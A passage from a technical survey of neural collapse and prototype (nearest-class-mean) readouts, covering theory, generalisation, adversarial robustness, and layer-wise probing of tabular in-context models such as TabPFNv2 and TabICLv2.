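$$w_c\cdot h+b_c=\alpha\,m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G)+\beta$$

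The squared distance from $h$ to the class mean expands in the same terms:

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2-2\,m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G)+r^2$$

Solving the second equation for $m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G)$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$w_c\cdot h+b_c=\beta+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2+r^2-\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2\Big)$$

Only the last term differs between classes, so the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest mean. This holds for every $h$, including representations that no training image has produced.

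The condition on the biases cancels the effect of where the representations are centred. If $\mu_G$ is at the origin, the condition requires only that all the biases be equal. The derivation doesn't use the equal angles. It doesn't strictly need equal lengths either, since a head can compensate for unequal ones by subtracting a further $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ from each bias, as the prototype readout's linear form does.

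Papyan and colleagues also prove that the first two properties imply the other two if the head is the best one for its representations. For squared error, Webb and Lowe showed in 1990 that the best weights are $W=\tfrac1C M^\top\Sigma_T^{\dagger}$, where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of all the representations and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse. This formula is closely related to LDA. Once the within-class spread is zero and the means are symmetric, $\Sigma_T$ has the same variance in every direction that the means span, so its pseudoinverse only rescales the means and $W$ is proportional to $M^\top$. For cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a theorem that gradient descent on fixed, separable representations tends towards the boundary with the widest margin.

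### Agreement without tight clusters

The within-class spread does not appear in the three equations. For example, two equally common classes in 100 dimensions might have means at +1 and −1 on the first axis and at 0 on all the others, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The variance within each class totals 100, while the variance between the class means is 1, so the classes are not tight clusters. A head whose weights are the two means, with no bias, classifies by the sign of the first coordinate alone, and so does the prototype readout. They therefore agree on every input, and both are right 84 per cent of the time.

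Agreement can also come from where the features lie. If every training image sits on its class mean and the head classifies them all correctly, the head and the prototype readout agree on the training set wherever the head's boundaries run between the means. Once a network reaches zero training error, its agreement with the readout on training images equals the readout's accuracy on them, so it provides little information about the head. The direction of the head's weights does matter for new images that land away from the means.

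In a real network the alignment is approximate, so the two rules have slightly different boundaries and disagree on inputs that fall between them. When clusters are tight, few inputs fall there. High agreement can therefore come from good alignment, tight clusters or both, so agreement alone does not measure how tight the clusters are.

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on training data, within-class spread in CIFAR-100 networks did not decrease significantly over training, although the measurements were noisy. The mismatch between the head and the nearest class mean still reached zero in the final layers.

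### Why training produces the pattern

Most of the theory begins with a simplification called the unconstrained-features model. It ignores the layers that compute the representations and lets the optimiser choose each training example's representation $h_i$ freely, together with the head. A common version minimises

$$\sum_i \ell(Wh_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

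where $\ell$ is the loss and the other terms penalise long weight vectors and long representations. The justification is that a large network can produce almost any representation it needs for its training set.

In this model, the within-class spread vanishes because all examples with the same label get the same representation. With the head fixed, each example's representation $h$ must minimise $\ell(Wh,y)+\tfrac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$, which depends on the example only through its label $y$. For cross-entropy and squared error, this expression is strictly convex in $h$, so each label has a single minimiser.

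The alignment of the head comes from its own weight decay. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to $w_c$ is zero when

$$\lambda_W w_c=\sum_i (y_{i,c}-p_{i,c})\,h_i$$

where $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the network gives that class. Suppose there are $n$ examples per class, all of them sit on their class means, and every wrong class gets the same small probability $q$. The right-hand side becomes $n(C-1)q\,\mu_c-nq\sum_{k\neq c}\mu_k$, which simplifies to $nCq\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)$. The weight vector is proportional to the centred class mean. The first equation also holds in a real network with weight decay on its head, wherever training has settled, because it involves only the head. Without collapse, though, the sum gives more weight to the examples the network is least sure about, and the result need not point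 along the class mean.

The class means end up with equal lengths and angles because the loss treats equally common classes alike and, when length is penalized, spreading the means as far apart as possible separates them with the smallest penalty. Several groups have proved that this collapsed arrangement is the model's best solution and that gradient descent on the model reaches it.

A real network cannot choose representations freely, since the same weights process every image. The model also leaves out the images themselves, so it cannot predict what happens to new ones. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, replaced the free representations with the output of a very wide two-layer network, followed by a linear head. They proved that wherever the training loss and its gradient are both small, each representation is close to

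$$h_i\approx W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}y_i$$

up to a constant factor, where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is the shortest vector that makes the head output exactly $y_i$. Many longer vectors would do so too, but the penalty on the weights favours the shortest, and examples with the same label share it. They also proved that gradient descent in the limit of very small steps reaches such points.

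Their proof shows only that within-class spread disappears. It assumes squared error, equally common classes, inputs of bounded length, a smooth and bounded activation function, and an infinitely wide first layer. It also requires weight decay and an entropy penalty that ordinary training doesn't include.

In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) studied architectures closer to those in use. ResNets and transformers are both stacks of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the representation it receives. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the best possible weights give an approximately collapsed last layer, and that the collapse gets closer to exact as the number of blocks grows.

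A rough calculation suggests why depth helps. Suppose $L$ blocks together have to move the representations by a fixed amount. Each block needs to move them by about $1/L$, which a block with one linear layer can do with weights of about that size. The total penalty on squared weights is then around $L\times 1/L^2=1/L$, so a very deep network can place its training representations anywhere with almost no penalty, which is close to what the unconstrained-features model assumes. In a block with two linear layers, the effects of the layers multiply, so each needs weights of about $1/\sqrt L$, and the total penalty no longer shrinks with depth. For such blocks, the theorem requires the weight decay to become weaker as blocks are added.

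The result holds for cross-entropy and squared error. It assumes that classes are equally common, that identical inputs always have the same label, and that the network uses layer normalisation, which gives every representation the same length and an average entry of zero. In experiments on image and language datasets, deeper networks did collapse more. But the theorem describes the best weights, not the weights that training finds. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that the optimiser also affects collapse.

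How long the collapse takes depends on the weight decay. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) derived two time scales for gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching a small training loss takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, while shrinking the within-class spread takes on the order of $1/(\lambda\eta)$. With weak weight decay, a network can therefore fit its training data long before its representations collapse. The analysis assumes squared error, layers that narrow towards the output, a smooth activation function and particular initial weights.

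### Collapse on training data and on new data

The degree of collapse varies even on training images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on the ImageNet sample. Random cropping and similar alterations of the training images, which Papyan and colleagues left out, add further spread. Networks trained on hard tasks may therefore stay well short of the limit the theorems describe.

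*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes collapse on the training set from two forms of collapse on test images. In the strong form, every test image lands on the point that belongs to its most probable class. The weak form only requires every test image to land on one of $C$ points, possibly the wrong one. Strong collapse is hardly possible because the definition requires it at every training-set size, so a network trained on ten images would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could.

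They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, until every network had zero training error and almost zero training loss. They then measured

$$\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\mu_y\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2}$$

separately on training and test images, using the means of whichever set they were measuring. For the weak form they replaced the class means with the centres that a clustering algorithm found. The ratio did not become negligible on any test set. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it appeared to go to zero on the training images and levelled off well above zero on the test images, under both definitions.

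Papyan and colleagues had found that agreement on test images keeps rising during training, in some of the same architectures and on the same datasets. Together, the two findings look much like the 100-dimensional example, because the test representations stay spread out while the head and the class means still give the same answers.

Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the spread of the test representations fell and that of the training representations rose. They stopped each run at the same very low training loss and expect the training spread to reach zero eventually at every size, so the rise may only mean that representations take longer to collapse when the training set is larger. The fall in test spread is expected, because a network that makes fewer errors must produce less scattered representations, at least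 in the directions its head uses.

### Does collapse make a network generalise?

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves performance on new data, because test accuracy tended to rise as collapse progressed. However, the median improvement between the first pass with zero training error and the last pass was only 0.35 percentage points, and DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent.

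Collapse and good performance on new images can each occur without the other. A network could map every training image onto its class mean and still classify new images at random. Hui and colleagues also note that networks trained on less than one pass through a very large dataset have no chance to collapse, yet can perform as well as networks that have fitted all their training data.

The most direct test is to train a network while preventing collapse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured clustering by

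$$\sum_{c\neq c'}\frac{V_c+V_{c'}}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}$$

where $V_c$ is the sum of squared distances from the examples of class $c$ to their mean. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. When they added a penalty that kept this value high during training on CIFAR-10, the network classified new images as well as one trained normally. Encouraging collapse made no difference to generalisation either.

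They contrast collapse with flatness, the property that small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. Penalising flat solutions did delay generalisation in both image networks and language models. They also prove that collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which may explain why collapse and good generalisation often appear together.

Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, used the same anti-collapse penalty on a ResNet18. They tracked how well each CIFAR-10 image's own class covers it, compared with the dataset as a whole. This measure changed in nearly the same way with and without the penalty. The result is weaker support than it may seem, because they computed the measure from the head's output scores, while the penalty acts on the layer before the head. The output scores can form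 clear groups even when that layer doesn't.

Sakamoto and Sato give more credit to collapse. They bound the error rate on new data by

$$\sum_c \pi_c\sum_{k\neq c}\left(1+\frac{a_{ck}^2}{v_c}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the frequency of class $c$, $v_c$ is its total within-class variance on new data, and $a_{ck}$ is how far its mean lies from the origin in the direction $w_c-w_k$, counted as zero if the mean lies on the wrong side. Less spread means a lower bound. They then studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and becomes good at new data only much later. In a four-layer network trained on MNIST with unusually large starting weights, test accuracy rose as the spread of the training representations shrank. Both happened sooner with stronger weight decay.

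Han and colleagues also studied grokking, using a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, but saw a different order of events. Clustering began to tighten while the network was still memorising, and flatness changed only when the network began to generalise. The two groups used different tasks and divided the spread by different quantities, so their findings on timing may not conflict. Their main claims don't conflict either, because the bound makes low spread one way to achieve a low error rate, and the suppression experiment shows that it is not the only way. The bound can also be very loose, because it counts variance in every direction. In the 100-dimensional example, it allows an error rate of 99 per cent, while the actual rate is 16 per cent.

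Collapse can be a drawback when representations are reused. Suppose a network sorts ten kinds of image into animals and objects, and maps every image, old or new, onto one of two points. A later classifier given only those points could name at most two of the ten kinds, so its accuracy would be at most 20 per cent if the kinds were equally common. Hui and colleagues tested a less extreme case by training networks on two broad classes and then fine-tuning them on the original classes. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, fine-tuning from a more collapsed stage of training gave lower accuracy on the original classes.

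### Agreement layer by layer

Everything so far concerns the last layer before the head, but researchers have also tested the prototype readout at earlier layers. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, define the mismatch at layer $j$ as the share of inputs for which

$$\arg\max_c g(x)_c\neq\arg\min_c\lVert g^{(j)}(x)-\mu_c^{(j)}\rVert$$

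where $g(x)$ is the network's final output, $g^{(j)}(x)$ is the representation at layer $j$ and $\mu_c^{(j)}$ is the class mean there, computed from training images. One minus this share is the agreement at that layer.

In ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks trained on five image datasets for 350 passes, the mismatch between the nearest class mean and the network's final answer was lower in deeper layers, on both training and test images. The language model BERT, fine-tuned on four two-class text tasks, showed a similar pattern. Alain and Bengio's linear probes had also improved with depth. The falling mismatch shows that the class means themselves also become better guides to the network's final answer.

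To find where in the network this happens, Parker and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on five image datasets with squared error, and measured every hidden layer on the training images. The within-class spread fell mostly in the earlier layers and levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through the last layer. The mismatch levelled off later than the spread did, presumably because the widening angles kept reducing it.

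For MNIST and the street-number dataset SVHN, the mismatch reached zero well before the last layer, but for CIFAR-100 it reached zero only in the final layers. Since these networks classify their training images almost perfectly, zero mismatch on those images means that choosing the nearest class mean also classifies almost all of them correctly. This doesn't show whether the nearest class mean at that layer would also match the head's prediction on new images.

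Ben-Shaul and Dekel also tried to produce the pattern deliberately by adding a term to the loss that pulls representations in the chosen layers towards their class means. The term reduced the mismatch in almost all layers. Test accuracy at the end of training rose from 54.11 to 56.65 per cent on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled images, but only from 93.82 to 93.88 on FashionMNIST and from 99.61 to 99.69 on MNIST. Pulling representations towards the class means may therefore help when labels are scarce, but the gains on the other two datasets are too small to conclude much from.

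### Agreement under adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, calculated to make a network misclassify it. It is a hard test for the prototype readout because the head's prediction changes while the image looks the same. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes, with three runs of each. They then altered each image in ten steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. This reduced the accuracy of normally trained networks to zero. Random noise of similar size barely affected neural collapse.

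When the researchers grouped the altered images by their true class, the representations no longer formed any orderly pattern. Grouping them by the class the network now predicted restored most of the order. On CIFAR-10, the average representation of the images predicted as a given class pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's original mean, although its length varied. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping". The attack only pushed each representation away from its true class, so it could have ended up between clusters, but it landed near the wrong class mean. At the last layer, the prototype readout therefore tends to make the same mistakes as the head.

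In earlier layers, however, the class means of the original training images still classified about 40 per cent of the altered images correctly, on both training and test data. The head misclassified all the altered images, so it can agree with this early-layer readout on at most about 60 per cent of them. But the attack targeted the network's final output, and one aimed at the early-layer readout might well defeat that too.

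Su and colleagues also plotted a "matching rate", which they define in the same way as agreement. They report that on altered training images its curve overlaps the curve for the readout's accuracy. The curves must overlap in a network that classifies all those images correctly, because the readout then agrees with the head exactly when the readout is right. In a normally trained network the head is wrong on all of them, so the readout can't be right and agree with the head on the same image. The overlap makes sense for such a network only if the comparison used the correct labels, which are also the head's predictions for the unaltered images. The rate plotted for normally trained networks is therefore probably not agreement on the altered images, and the limit of 60 per cent is the safer guide.

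Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered during training, produced collapse on both the original and the altered training images. Both sets clustered around the same class means, though the altered images stayed more widely spread. A network can also resist these attacks without collapsing, as happened with TRADES, another method for making networks robust. TRADES balances accuracy on original images against stability under attack. It too drove its training loss towards zero, but it left the within-class spread roughly ten times larger than adversarial training did, and the class means did not approach the symmetric arrangement.

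## Does one readout fit different networks of equal accuracy?

The image classifiers in the last section each learned one fixed set of classes, and there is a theory of why their class means work. Other accurate networks may arrange their classes differently. In May 2026, Biloš and colleagues compared three networks for tabular data, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, whose average accuracies are within about one percentage point of each other. Class means reproduced TabICLv2's answers well, Mitra's less well and TabPFNv2's badly, although how the researchers computed the means may have made the match for TabPFNv2 look worse than it is.

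### Predicting from a table without retraining

Most classifiers need new training for every dataset. A tabular foundation model such as TabICLv2 trains only once, usually on artificial tables. It then uses the context rows of any new table to label the query rows without changing its weights, a process called in-context learning (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026, *Is One Layer Enough?*). The same weights can predict missing diagnoses in a table of patients and unknown quality in a table of wines.

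Query rows get information from the context rows through attention. For each row, an attention step assigns the context rows weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted average of their contents to that row's vector. A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

A class mean is therefore specific to one table rather than to the network. Neural collapse describes what happens to examples while a network's weights adapt to them, so it gives no direct reason to expect class means to work on a new table whose classes were not used in training.

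The three networks process the table differently. TabPFNv2, with 7 million weights, keeps a separate vector for every cell. Each of its 12 blocks mixes information between rows within a column, and between columns within a row. Mitra has 76 million weights and also works cell by cell in 12 blocks. However, it keeps each row's label in a separate slot and doesn't encode column position, so reordering the columns doesn't change its predictions.

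TabICLv2 has 28 million weights. It first compresses each row into a single vector, using three column-embedding blocks and three row-interaction blocks. It then adds the labels to the context rows and passes all the rows through a main stack of 12 more blocks, which holds about 95 per cent of the weights.

### Four readouts on three networks

Biloš and colleagues used 49 classification datasets, each with 150 to 2,000 rows and two to ten classes. Four were artificial and the rest came from public collections. They repeated each test with five random seeds, which for the real datasets meant five different splits into context and query rows. They averaged the results first over seeds and then over datasets.

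Besides the prototype readout, kNN and a linear probe, they tried an attention-weighted vote. It takes the weight $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ that head $h$ gives to context row $i$ and adds up the weights for each class:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\alpha_i^{(h)}$$

The vote resembles kNN, except that the weights come from the network's attention rather than from distances. For TabPFNv2, the researchers took the weights from the tenth block, which has the most concentrated attention for all 49 datasets and where the largest weight averages 0.925. For TabICLv2, they used the block with the most concentrated attention for each dataset.

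| Network | Native head | Attention vote | kNN (k = 5) | Prototype | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

On TabICLv2, every readout works except the vote, which scores below the 0.498 that always predicting the most common class would achieve. On one dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes, the vote was right only 4.3 per cent of the time, well below chance. A separate measurement by Biloš and colleagues may explain this. After allowing for how close the rows were to each other, they found no dataset on which TabICLv2's attention favoured rows of the same class, and on 43 of the 49 datasets it gave those rows significantly less weight than expected.

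TabPFNv2 shows the opposite pattern. The vote is 5 points less accurate than the native head, while the prototype readout is 33 points less accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 25 to 41). On the same digits, the prototype readout scored 0.161 and the native head scored 0.969.

On Mitra, as on TabPFNv2, the vote does best, but the prototype readout is only 9 points less accurate than the native head. The Mitra figures are less certain because they come from one split per dataset. The researchers say that the vote narrowly misses their standard for a faithful rule on Mitra, although its average shortfall there is slightly smaller than on TabPFNv2.

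Biloš and colleagues conclude that each network needs a readout suited to it. The accuracies support this more clearly than the agreement figures do. The vote taken from TabPFNv2 agrees with TabPFNv2's own head on 87.4 per cent of queries and with TabICLv2's head on 86.2 per cent, so it describes its own network hardly better than the other network. On TabICLv2, kNN agrees with the native head on 93.6 per cent of queries, slightly more than the prototype readout's 92.2 per cent. Prototype readouts computed from the two networks' representations agree with each other on only 54.2 per cent of queries, whereas the two native heads agree on 93.4 per cent.

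The result for TabICLv2 also holds for its predecessors. TabICL v1 and v1.1 both have a native accuracy of 0.852. Their prototype readouts score 0.828 and 0.830, their kNN readouts 0.836 and 0.842, and their votes 0.590 and 0.626. The ordering is the same in all three releases, but the prototype readout falls more than two points short of native accuracy in the older two and only one point short in TabICLv2. The releases share most of their design, so they are better evidence about this family than about tabular models in general.

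### Labelled rows as guides to unlabelled ones

Only context rows enter the network with labels, so context rows of the same class might cluster simply because they share a label. This could explain a failure of the prototype readout, but not its success on TabICLv2, where query rows have to end up near the right class mean without a label.

Suppose that the rows of class A start at (−1, 0) and those of class B at (1, 0), and that labels add (0, 5) to A's context rows and (0, −4) to B's. The context means are then (−1, 5) and (1, −4), while the query rows stay where they were. A query from class A has a squared distance of 25 to its own mean and 4 + 16 = 20 to B's, so the prototype readout assigns it to B. The readout also assigns every query from class B to B, so it is right half the time, even though the two classes are separate among the context rows and among the query rows. A maximum-margin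 linear probe fitted to the context rows makes the same mistakes.

Several studies suggest that TabPFN has this problem. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) proposes a way to get comparable vectors for labelled and unlabelled rows. The method divides the labelled rows into folds and passes each fold through the network as unlabelled queries, with the other folds as context. The classes then become nearly separable, especially after the intermediate layers. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a tabular model for biological data, uses the same method with ten folds, because a training row's vector would otherwise depend on a label that a test row lacks.

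*Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) tested the effect on TabPFN v2.5, a later release. In one setting, the training rows had their real labels and the test rows had zeros. In the other, all rows had zeros. Classifiers trained on the resulting vectors did better in the second setting, even though the network had received no information about the labels. The harm from the mismatch between training and test rows evidently outweighed the benefit of the real labels.

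Some of Biloš and colleagues' results for TabPFNv2 also look like a mismatch. They fitted linear probes to context rows and tested them on query rows. The probes scored below 0.498 after eight of the first nine blocks, so always predicting the most common class would have been more accurate in most cases. Accuracy then rose to 0.780 after the tenth block and 0.798 after the eleventh, but fell to 0.602 after the last. In contrast, *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* finds that the last layer is the best single layer on average when vectors are computed fold by fold, as *TabOmics* reports.

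Biloš and colleagues also trained a new nonlinear head, with one hidden layer as wide as the native head's, on the final vectors of TabPFNv2's context rows. On the 42 datasets where the comparison was possible, it was 25 points less accurate than the native head. The native head predicts from the query rows' vectors, so those vectors must contain the information needed to classify the rows. A shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain the gap, because a head trained the same way on TabICLv2 came within one point of that model's native head.

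The researchers also tried choosing the best layer for each dataset by its held-out accuracy. For the prototype readout on TabPFNv2, they typically chose the first layer, and query accuracy fell from 0.523 to 0.305. Choosing a layer this way should not lower accuracy so much if the held-out rows resemble the queries. The drop would make sense if the held-out rows were context rows, because their own labels would be easiest to read in the first layer.

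The 0.523 figure probably understates how well class means could work on TabPFNv2. A fairer test would compute the means from rows passed through the network fold by fold. The result shows that the means of labelled rows are poor guides to TabPFNv2's unlabelled rows, but the unlabelled rows may still group around means of their own. The smaller shortfall on Mitra fits this explanation, because the researchers left out Mitra's label slot when they averaged each row's cells into one vector. The evidence that the vote fails on TabICLv2 is stronger, because the vote doesn't compare labelled vectors with unlabelled ones.

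### From separable classes to usable class means

TabICLv2's classes are already largely separable before the main stack begins. Biloš and colleagues measured the prototype and kNN readouts throughout the stack, and a linear probe at its two ends:

| Point in the main stack | Prototype | kNN (k = 5) | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.735 | – | 0.812 |
| After block 1 | 0.761 | 0.824 | – |
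| After block 4 | 0.804 | 0.829 | – |
| After block 6 | 0.823 | 0.832 | – |
| After block 9 | 0.834 | 0.847 | – |
| After block 12 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.859 |

Between the input and the last block, the linear probe gains 4.7 points and the prototype readout gains 11.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 7.7 points to 0.5. The later layers therefore seem mostly to make linearly separable classes identifiable by their means. This is an inference from the study's separate tables for the two readouts. Biloš and colleagues did not test it directly.

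They describe the change differently, citing the probe's 0.812 as evidence that the "class-clustered geometry" exists before the main stack. But a linear probe can succeed without any clustering, as the earlier example of two parallel lines showed. The prototype readout's 0.735 at the same point suggests that the clustering was far from complete.

The researchers also seem too dismissive of the main stack when they conclude that it adds only marginal accuracy. They base this on kNN scoring 0.824 after the stack's first block, compared with 0.864 for the whole network. But kNN scores 0.772 on the table's raw columns. Everything up to and including the first block adds 5.2 points, and the other 11 blocks and the head add 4.0. These later stages therefore provide more than two-fifths of the total gain, though they require a very large number of weights.

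The label mismatch might account for some of the gap at the input. Biloš and colleagues say that TabICLv2 adds labels to the context rows just before the main stack, which would leave context and query rows comparable at the input. But they also mention a "target-aware embedding" that the first TabICL release lacked. If this adds labels during column embedding, the class means at the input may be slightly misplaced for the queries.

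### Removing labels, blocks and attention

Biloš and colleagues tested how TabICLv2 uses the labels by changing them. Replacing the label vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by 44 points. Shuffling the labels among the context rows, or replacing the learned label vectors with random ones, reduced accuracy to chance.

Renaming every class, so that class 1 became class 2 and so on, changed accuracy by a median of 0.01 points, and 41 of the 49 datasets stayed within one point. Swapping the labels of only two classes cut accuracy on those classes by 76 points, as expected if the predictions follow the labels in the context rows. The labels evidently serve to group the rows, and the particular number given to each group hardly matters.

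Removing the labels also reduced a linear probe's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.12. The lower score probably comes from a probe fitted before the removal and then applied to vectors that had moved, since a probe refitted afterward could at least learn to predict the most common class and score about 0.50. The drop therefore probably doesn't prove that the class structure disappears without labels. The starting value of 0.81 also matches the probe's accuracy at the input to the main stack. If the researchers measured it there, the labels must reach TabICLv2's early stages, because labels added later couldn't affect a probe at the input.

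Any such early route isn't enough to produce the predictions. On ten datasets, shuffling the context labels cut accuracy from 0.891 to 0.502. Replacing the output of the last column-embedding block with its output from a normal run raised accuracy only to 0.538. Most of the useful label information therefore enters after that block.

TabICLv2 depends most on its last column-embedding block, which compresses each row into one vector. Disabling this block reduced accuracy from 0.864 to 0.583. At the input to the main stack, the accuracy of a linear probe fitted before the block was disabled fell from 0.812 to 0.555, but a probe fitted afterwards reached 0.752. Most of the class information was therefore still present, but in a form that the rest of the network could not use.

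No single block of the main stack matters nearly as much. Disabling the first, sixth or last block lowered accuracy by 0.4, 1.8 and 0.1 points, respectively. Each block also contains a small feed-forward network that processes each row separately. Disabling any one of these networks lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points on average. TabPFNv2 is far more fragile. Disabling the feed-forward part of any one block lowered its accuracy on ten datasets from 0.874 to 0.415.

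Biloš and colleagues also made attention uniform, so that every row gives all the context rows the same weight. Doing this in only the tenth block of TabPFNv2 reduced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488 on ten datasets. This is roughly the accuracy one would expect if the network relied on an attention-weighted vote, because such a vote always picks the most common class when the weights are equal.

TabICLv2 lost only 2.3 points when its first main block had uniform attention, and 0.2 when its last block did. Longer runs of blocks mattered more:

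| Blocks with uniform attention | Accuracy of TabICLv2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.862 |
| First six | 0.789 |
| Last six | 0.737 |
| All twelve | 0.572 |

With uniform attention in every block, the network is much less accurate than a linear probe on the stack's input. The loss varies widely between datasets. Of the 48 in this breakdown, 12 lost no more than five points, while nine lost more than 50. The blocks can evidently compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time understates their combined usefulness.

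### What other layer-by-layer studies find

*Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2025) studied the first two versions of TabPFN and an earlier version of TabICL on 15 two-class tasks. The same authors' 2026 study covers six models and 49 two-class tasks, mostly different from the 49 datasets above. Both studies avoided the label mismatch by moving half of the training rows into the query set and fitting the probes only to query rows.

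In the later study, Balef and colleagues trained a separate head for each layer and found that all six models, including TabPFNv2, gave good predictions in early layers. The original head did badly there, which they attribute to the early representations not being aligned with that head. Biloš and colleagues, by contrast, report that classes in TabPFNv2 first become readable at the tenth block. The studies use different tasks and measures of performance, but much of the disagreement seems likely to come from the choice of rows for fitting the probes.

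Balef and colleagues also measured a "separation gap", the average distance between rows of different classes minus the average distance between rows of the same class. It generally grew with depth in all six models. To see what this means for class means, suppose that two equally weighted classes have total variances $V_A$ and $V_B$ and that their means are $D$ apart. If the distances are squared straight-line distances, the gap is

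$$(V_A+V_B+D^2)-(V_A+V_B)=D^2$$

A growing gap of this kind shows that the class means are moving apart, whether or not the classes are getting tighter. Balef and colleagues mainly used cosine distance, for which the equation doesn't hold exactly, but there too a growing gap shouldn't be taken as evidence of tighter classes.

Probes by Balef and colleagues (2025) give some support to the idea that TabICL's later layers mostly rearrange existing information. A probe fitted to one layer generally worked better on later layers than on earlier ones, which suggests that layers keep old information and add new features. This asymmetry was weakest in TabICL, and removing its final layers barely reduced performance.

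In the 2026 study, TabICL depended less on its first layers than most of the other models, probably because its column and row stages had already produced useful vectors. When the researchers skipped a middle or late layer in any model, the later layers usually compensated. They also trained a small model that applies one layer six times. It performed almost as well as a six-layer model with about five times as many weights, while applying the layer only once gave clearly worse results. The layers in these models may therefore largely repeat similar small corrections.

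The layer that matters most can depend on the data. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the 18-layer regression version of TabPFN-2.5 on two artificial tasks. In both tasks, one attention head mattered far more than the others. Disabling it did the most damage in the first layer when the target was $ab+c$, and in the seventeenth when the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. Two tasks are too few to explain the difference. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) also probed TabPFN's internal representations, and Biloš and colleagues cite it as tracing task-relevant logic to the middle layers.

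Gupta and colleagues also copied the complete state of a layer from a normal run into a run with corrupted inputs. This restored the prediction almost perfectly at every layer. After the copy, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the normal run, so they have to produce the same prediction. The test therefore can't show which layer is responsible for the prediction, though Gupta and colleagues take the result as a sign that the information is widely distributed. Biloš and colleagues report perfect recovery from a similar test, which has the same limitation.

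### No simple readout for regression

TabICLv2 also has a regression version, which predicts a number instead of a class. Biloš and colleagues tested it on ten datasets and measured its accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The network scored 0.805.

Regression has no classes to average, so the researchers tried other simple rules. A linear probe scored at most 0.07 at any layer of the main stack, and fell to −0.47 after the last block. An attention-weighted average of the context rows' target values scored at most 0.09. Averaging the targets of the five nearest context rows scored 0.577, and the results had a correlation of 0.86 with the network's predictions. Rows with similar targets therefore tend to be near each other, but none of these rules performs nearly well enough to replace the native head.

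Biloš and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear regression head. That can't be the whole explanation, because TabICLv2's classification head also has a hidden layer, and a linear probe almost matches it. The two versions also use the last block differently. Disabling it lowers classification accuracy by 0.1 points, but lowers regression $R^2$ to −1.16. Balef and colleagues (2026) found that the final layers of TabPFN models also matter more for regression. They suggest this is because the regression head has to distinguish up to 5,000 output ranges, while a classification head handles only a few classes.

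TabPFNv2's vote transfers better to regression. The attention-weighted average of the context targets had correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 with the network's predictions on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was a dataset on forest fires, where the network did slightly worse than predicting the average.

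## What geometry makes class means sufficient when classes are widely spread?

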